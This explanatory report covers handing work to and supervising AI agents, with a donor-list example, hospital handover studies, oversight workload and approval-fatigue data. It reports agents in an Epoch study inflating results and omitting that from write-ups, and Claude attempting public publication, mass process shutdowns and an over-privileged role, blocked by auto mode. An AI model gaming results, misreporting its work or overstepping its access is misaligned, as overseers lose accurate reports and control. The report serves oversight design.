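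| Uncertainty | What might be wrong or out of date? | "I last read the live file at 11. Three postcodes look wrong, but I couldn't check them." |
| Authority | What may the next person do without asking? | "You may correct addresses. Only the manager can approve a merge or send the list to the printer." |
| Next step | What should happen first, by when, and what if it can't? | "Compare the 12 pairs by 3 today. If the live file has changed since 11, rerun the matching first." |

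Daniel should first check the state described in the note against the files, since the note may be wrong. He then restates the job in his own words, including what he will do first and what he may not do, and the agent or the manager corrects him if necessary. He takes responsibility only after that, so that nobody assumes in the meantime that someone else is watching for the manager's answer.

When another agent takes over, the procedure is the same, except that someone should also confirm that the note is in the new agent's context, since the agent has only the information its software loads. It also helps to ask a test question, such as what the agent would do with a mother and daughter at the same address. As with context files for coding agents, the note should be short and leave out anything the new agent can easily find.

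The reasons are the easiest part of a handover to leave out and the hardest to recover. Without them, Daniel can see that the agent left 12 pairs alone, but not whether it judged each pair to be two different people or ran out of time. He might redo finished work or trust a judgement the agent never made.

Small handovers also happen during the work, whenever a person edits something the agent is using. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), users changed the code while agents were working on it, sometimes in a way that conflicted with the task. Some agents failed after such an edit on tasks they had solved without one, and in 63 percent of these failures the conflicting change was still active when the agent finished. Some models seem to have deferred to the user's code instead of questioning it. A one-line note from the user would probably help the agent tell a deliberate change from a slip. If Daniel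 changes a postcode without leaving a note, the agent should check it or ask him rather than automatically accept the change or silently undo it.

### What hospitals learned about handovers

The strongest evidence for structured handovers comes from medicine, where doctors pass on their patients at every change of shift. I-PASS is a widely used format. The Hospitalist lists its five parts: how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of actions, what to watch for and what to do if it happens, and a synthesis in which the incoming doctor restates the information. This restatement is a routine form of grounding.

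In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues tested a programme built around I-PASS with trainee doctors in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada. The study covered 10,740 admissions between 2011 and 2013.

| Rate per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
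| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |

Handovers did not take significantly longer, according to The Hospitalist (2015). But the study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a control group, so other improvements in care during those years could explain part of the result. The hospitals also introduced training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep the programme going, so the effect of the format alone is unknown.

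Later studies support the programme with some reservations. Starmer, Spector, O'Toole and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended it to 32 hospitals and other specialties. Harmful events fell by almost half (Medical Xpress, *Improved hospital 'handoffs' cut adverse events by almost half*, 2022). In orthopaedic surgery, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers. Eight of nine quality measures were still better after 18 months, but the hospital readmission rate did not change significantly. Better notes may have had little effect on readmissions, or readmissions may have depended mostly on other factors.

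Doctors also stop following the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this its most evident limitation and cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73 to 96 percent and halved communication errors.

None of these studies involved AI agents, but some of the lessons probably apply to them. A fixed order makes a missing part easy to notice. Software can reject a handover with an empty field but can't verify that a completed field is accurate, so the receiver still has to check the files. The plan for what might go wrong seems especially useful for an agent, which may otherwise carry on after the situation has changed.

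The receiver's synthesis transfers less well to agents. A doctor who has misunderstood a case will often hesitate or leave something out when restating it. An agent can fluently restate almost any note and, as Zhou and colleagues found, may then act against it. A person handing work to an agent should therefore also watch its first step on a difficult case, such as one of the 12 similar pairs.

I-PASS can also leave out things that an agent needs. Doctors on the same ward share years of training and mostly know what a colleague is allowed to decide, so the format has no separate heading for reasons or authority. An agent shares less of that background, so its note should include both. Gaps in an agent's note can be easier to fill, though. A doctor who has gone home may be asleep, but if the software logs the agent's work, the agent's successor can look up what it did on Wednesday, and the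 manager can check whether the note left anything out.

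## Supervising one agent or many

Daniel works as the agent's teammate and corrects addresses in the donor file himself, so he comes across most of the agent's changes as he works. The manager supervises the agent and may see the list only when it asks for approval, but she is responsible for the mailing and has to step in if something goes wrong.

A supervisor has to look for information that a teammate picks up while doing the work. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, applies an idea from cognitive systems engineering (a branch of safety science that began in the early 1980s) that automation changes the kind of work people do, not just the amount. Instead of comparing rows, the manager now decides when to look at the agent's work, which parts to read and what to believe.

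She can stay "in the loop", where the agent waits for her approval before it acts, or "on the loop", where it acts while she watches and can stop it. According to the National Academies report, nobody should expect people on the loop to catch errors before they happen, although they can switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards. Being on the loop is therefore fine while the agent removes rows from a copy of the list, but not when it sends letters.

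Even the best models still need a supervisor for much office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### What people lose when they only watch

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they have to take over.

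In a 1995 study by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with an expert system that did varying amounts of the work, then had to continue without it when it failed. Automation lowered their situation awareness, and lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People still noticed the relevant facts but understood less of what they meant, probably because they had been watching decisions instead of making them.

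Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked, but it reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the system failed. The harm was most likely once a system went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, as AI agents do.

Agents also fail differently from the older systems. An operator usually knows when an expert system has stopped working, but an agent that has misread the goal may keep working and report progress. Its supervisor therefore needs situation awareness to notice the failure as well as to take over.

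Recent evidence on agents is mostly about what supervisors do rather than what they are aware of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who oversee coding agents. The developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They became so distant from the code that they had trouble finding and fixing even simple problems. This fits the older findings, but a direct test would use SAGAT to compare supervisors' situation awareness with that of people who had done the work themselves.

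### How many agents one person can serve

Suppose the manager also has agents writing thank-you letters and booking halls. Researchers who study teams of robots call the number that one person can handle the fan-out, and estimate it like this:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long an agent can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long each check takes. If an agent can run alone for 20 minutes and a check takes 4, the manager can check five other agents while the first one works, so she can supervise six in total (20 / 4 + 1).

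This leaves out the time she needs to remember what each agent was doing. If remembering adds 3 minutes, each check takes 7, and the fan-out falls to 20 / 7 + 1 = 3.9. She can serve three agents without keeping any of them waiting. With a fourth, each agent would wait about a minute per round, because four checks take 28 minutes and each agent is ready again after 27.

If she runs six agents anyway, six checks take 42 minutes, so each agent waits 15 minutes per round. She could avoid the waiting by limiting each check to 4 minutes, but she would spend 3 of those minutes remembering and only 1 checking. This is more dangerous than letting the agents wait, because all six stay busy and nothing looks wrong.

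Even if she remembers everything, she can supervise at most six agents, and only if they need her at evenly spaced moments and she does nothing else all day. If she wants half her time for other work, she can supervise three. A good status note that cuts the rebuilding time from 3 minutes to 1 raises the fan-out from 3.9 to 5.

Neglect time, or how long a manager can safely ignore an agent, is also easy to overestimate because it may be much shorter than the time the agent can run. A robot that needs help often stops moving, but an agent may make a mistake five minutes into a 45-minute run and keep going. When several agents do stop with questions, the best order for answering them depends on the whole queue, as Wang and colleagues showed.

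### How people supervise agents now

The AI companies have the most data on supervision, because their software records it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

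Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though someone who approves every action can refuse one without interrupting, so a new user's low interruption rate doesn't mean they supervise less. People who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so much of this supervision is the kind of repair that teammates do.

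When agents that outside developers had built on Claude worked on the simplest tasks, 87 percent of their actions had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex tasks. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's data on how many agents people run at once. It counted overlapping work by Codex, the company's agent for coding and office tasks, in the week before June 11, 2026. Among users outside OpenAI, 64 percent of those with personal accounts and 67 percent of those with business accounts never ran two agents at the same time. Inside OpenAI, only 11 percent worked with one agent at a time, and 29 percent ran five or more at once at some point in the week.

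These figures are peaks, and an overlap of just over 30 seconds was enough to count, so they don't show that anyone supervised five agents all day. Johnston and colleagues also say that OpenAI is not typical, since its staff know the models well and can use them without limit.

The heaviest users probably can't check everything closely. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day. If each 20 minutes of that work needed a 4-minute check, checking would take more than 14 hours a day. These employees must check less often, check faster or give their agents work that needs little attention.

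Anthropic's own staff face the same limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded with what the report calls "meta-work", such as monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what agents are doing.

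Estimates of how much time this takes are less certain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), citing the Guardian, says that employees spend about 22 percent of their time managing agents. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the Anthropic report, gives the earlier figure as 10 percent. The estimate comes from an analysis of chat summaries, which may miss time spent silently reading an agent's work.

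According to the same summary, agents spent about 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead describes the figure as the share of delays that came from waiting for human input. Either way, people were the bottleneck, but that isn't necessarily a problem. Hochstein points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits an hour for a careful answer may be more useful than one that gets a careless answer immediately.

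None of this data can show whether supervision works. A log records that someone clicked "approve", but not whether they understood the command. It also can't show which mistakes went unnoticed or whether people interrupted at the right moment. The data also comes from companies that sell agents and gain if people trust agents with more work. Outside researchers questioned the motives behind Anthropic's employment report, which appeared shortly before an expected stock-market listing.

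### Approvals that nobody reads

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this can lead to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were safe.

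An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Anthropic also gave these commands to auto mode, an automatic check that blocks risky actions. The table combines the results.

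| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 14 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89 percent. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains much of this decline, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

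The comparison favours auto mode in some ways. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the results don't include how often either side blocked a safe command. The testers were also working in an unfamiliar test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little of the knowledge that gives a person the main advantage over an automatic check, such as knowing that a storage volume labelled "test" holds live customer data. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

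The early catch rate matters as much as the decline. If people miss 83 percent of dangerous commands when they are fresh, asking them less often won't be enough, and they will also need questions they can judge. Users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans but 3 percent of permission prompts. They may reject many plans for reasons of taste, and people in the earlier experiment on everyday tasks trusted most of the flawed plans they saw. But a plan at least describes a choice the user knows something about, which a single command often doesn't.

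Far fewer approvals would cover the riskiest steps. In Anthropic's February data, only 0.8 percent of actions by outside developers' agents appeared to be irreversible. If an agent asked for approval only before those actions, it would ask about 8 times per 1,000 actions, which is few enough for someone to read each request properly. The number will vary widely between jobs, and the 0.8 percent figure depends on Claude's classifications.

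### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues go beyond approval fatigue and argue that current agents damage the abilities people need to oversee them. A user has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's steps, foreseeing side effects and tracking a plan that changes quickly. The agent produces more text than the user can read, so they fall back on shortcuts such as trusting a fluent explanation. They also do less of the work themselves and gradually lose the skill to judge it.

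They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever is easy to skim, training may unintentionally reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful supervision even harder.

There is good evidence that people lose awareness when they only monitor, and the 1,053-tester experiment suggests that attention fades within a session. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is less direct, because some of it comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Nobody has shown that the feedback loop occurs. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which is some evidence against a simple decline, although those interruptions may not have caught the mistakes that mattered.

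One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people only evaluate the results a search engine returns, whereas they are expected to authorise an agent's actions while a longer plan is under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but note that a tired person may not read them and that an explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Their reply to the first objection is weaker, because people can also adapt to a harder task if they find out when they were wrong, although supervisors often don't find out.

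The paper argues that better-aligned models won't make oversight unnecessary, because safety rules require it now and flexible systems will always fail sometimes. This seems right for today's agents. But if future agents fail much less often, the irony of automation will make the remaining failures harder for people to catch, so organisations will need another safeguard against them.

The paper's remedies are designed around a supervisor's limited attention. Software can check anything that needs no judgement, and the agent can finish a sensible unit of work before presenting all the changes together. Employers can schedule breaks, share long jobs between several people and have staff regularly do some of the work without AI. The charity's manager might clean 50 rows by hand every few months so that she can still recognise a bad merge.

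An organisation can also plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether supervisors catch them. Unlike usage logs, this gives direct evidence of whether oversight works. But it is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may resent it or learn to look only for planted errors. Using the results to decide when someone needs a break would be fairer than using them to judge performance.

### Why the agent's report is not enough

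A busy supervisor will be tempted to read only the agent's summary, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes what this can miss. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the equivalent of 3,000 hours on one AI chip each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. Neither model came close to a recent human method it had not seen.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance between runs, so the best of many runs will look good even if the method does nothing. If the standard deviation is 1 point, for example, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 wrote during the work that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but it mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol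 left its repeats out entirely. Both also described their methods as more original than they were.

Owen and Bye report that the write-ups contained no direct falsehoods but omitted facts that would have changed a reader's conclusion. A supervisor could have verified every sentence and still been misled. The researchers found the problem in the transcripts and had to check every result themselves.

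This was one difficult research task, so it isn't evidence of how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. But it does show that a supervisor needs to ask what a summary leaves out. For an experiment, that includes how many runs the agent made and how it chose which one to report. For the donor list, it includes how many rows the agent tried to match, how many it skipped and whether any step failed.

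### A supervision routine

The table sets out a routine for the donor list, based on the evidence above. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| When to check | What the manager does | Evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | Agrees the matching rule and limits what the agent can change | The permission settings |
| After the first difficult case | Compares the result with what she expected | The original rows and the new ones |
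| At a set time, even if all seems well | Makes sure that the agent is still doing the agreed job | The list of changed files and the log of recent actions |
| After an error or an outside change | Pauses the agent and works out the current state | The error message and the file's history |
| Before a step that is hard to undo | Approves that exact step | The item's unique identifier and a backup she has opened |
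| When the agent says it has finished | Checks the totals and reads some of the results | Row counts and a sample that she or other software picks at random |

The set times matter because people rate the more serious failures as harder to notice. She can base the interval on how much work she is willing to lose. An hour may be fine if the agent is working on a copy, but even ten minutes may be too long if it is changing the live list while Daniel edits it.

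A small sample can miss a problem. If 5 percent of the agent's thank-you letters contain a mistake, a random sample of 20 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance. If the agent removed only 46 rows, she should read them all. Sampling also often misses rare but serious mistakes, so she should always check unusual cases such as large donors and relatives who share an address.

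Software should always require approval for some actions, however well the agent has done so far. These include deleting or overwriting the only copy of something, sending anything outside the organisation, spending money, changing live systems, and giving the agent more access or weakening the controls on it.

Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices that show why. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. When asked to set up read-only access to billing records, it chose a role with full control of the account. Auto mode blocked all three actions. Each was a step towards what a person had asked for, so a supervisor who checked only whether the agent was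 working on the right task might have approved it.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its use. A system that cleans a donor list would not normally count as high-risk.

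| Article 14 expects overseers to be able to | Matching part of the routine |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Test a difficult case and check at set times |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | Write down the expected result before looking |
| Interpret the output correctly | Compare the summary with the files and logs |
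| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Keep a backup and approve steps that are hard to undo |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | Pause the agent after an error or an outside change |

The routine is more specific than Article 14, which doesn't set checking times, limit how many systems one person may oversee or list actions that always need approval. The article's main specific rule is that when a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do while barely addressing whether they realistically can. An employer could provide a stop button and a trained supervisor but still assign that supervisor 20 agents to watch.

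As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act would have applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Organisations that must comply should therefore check the date in the Act's current consolidated text.
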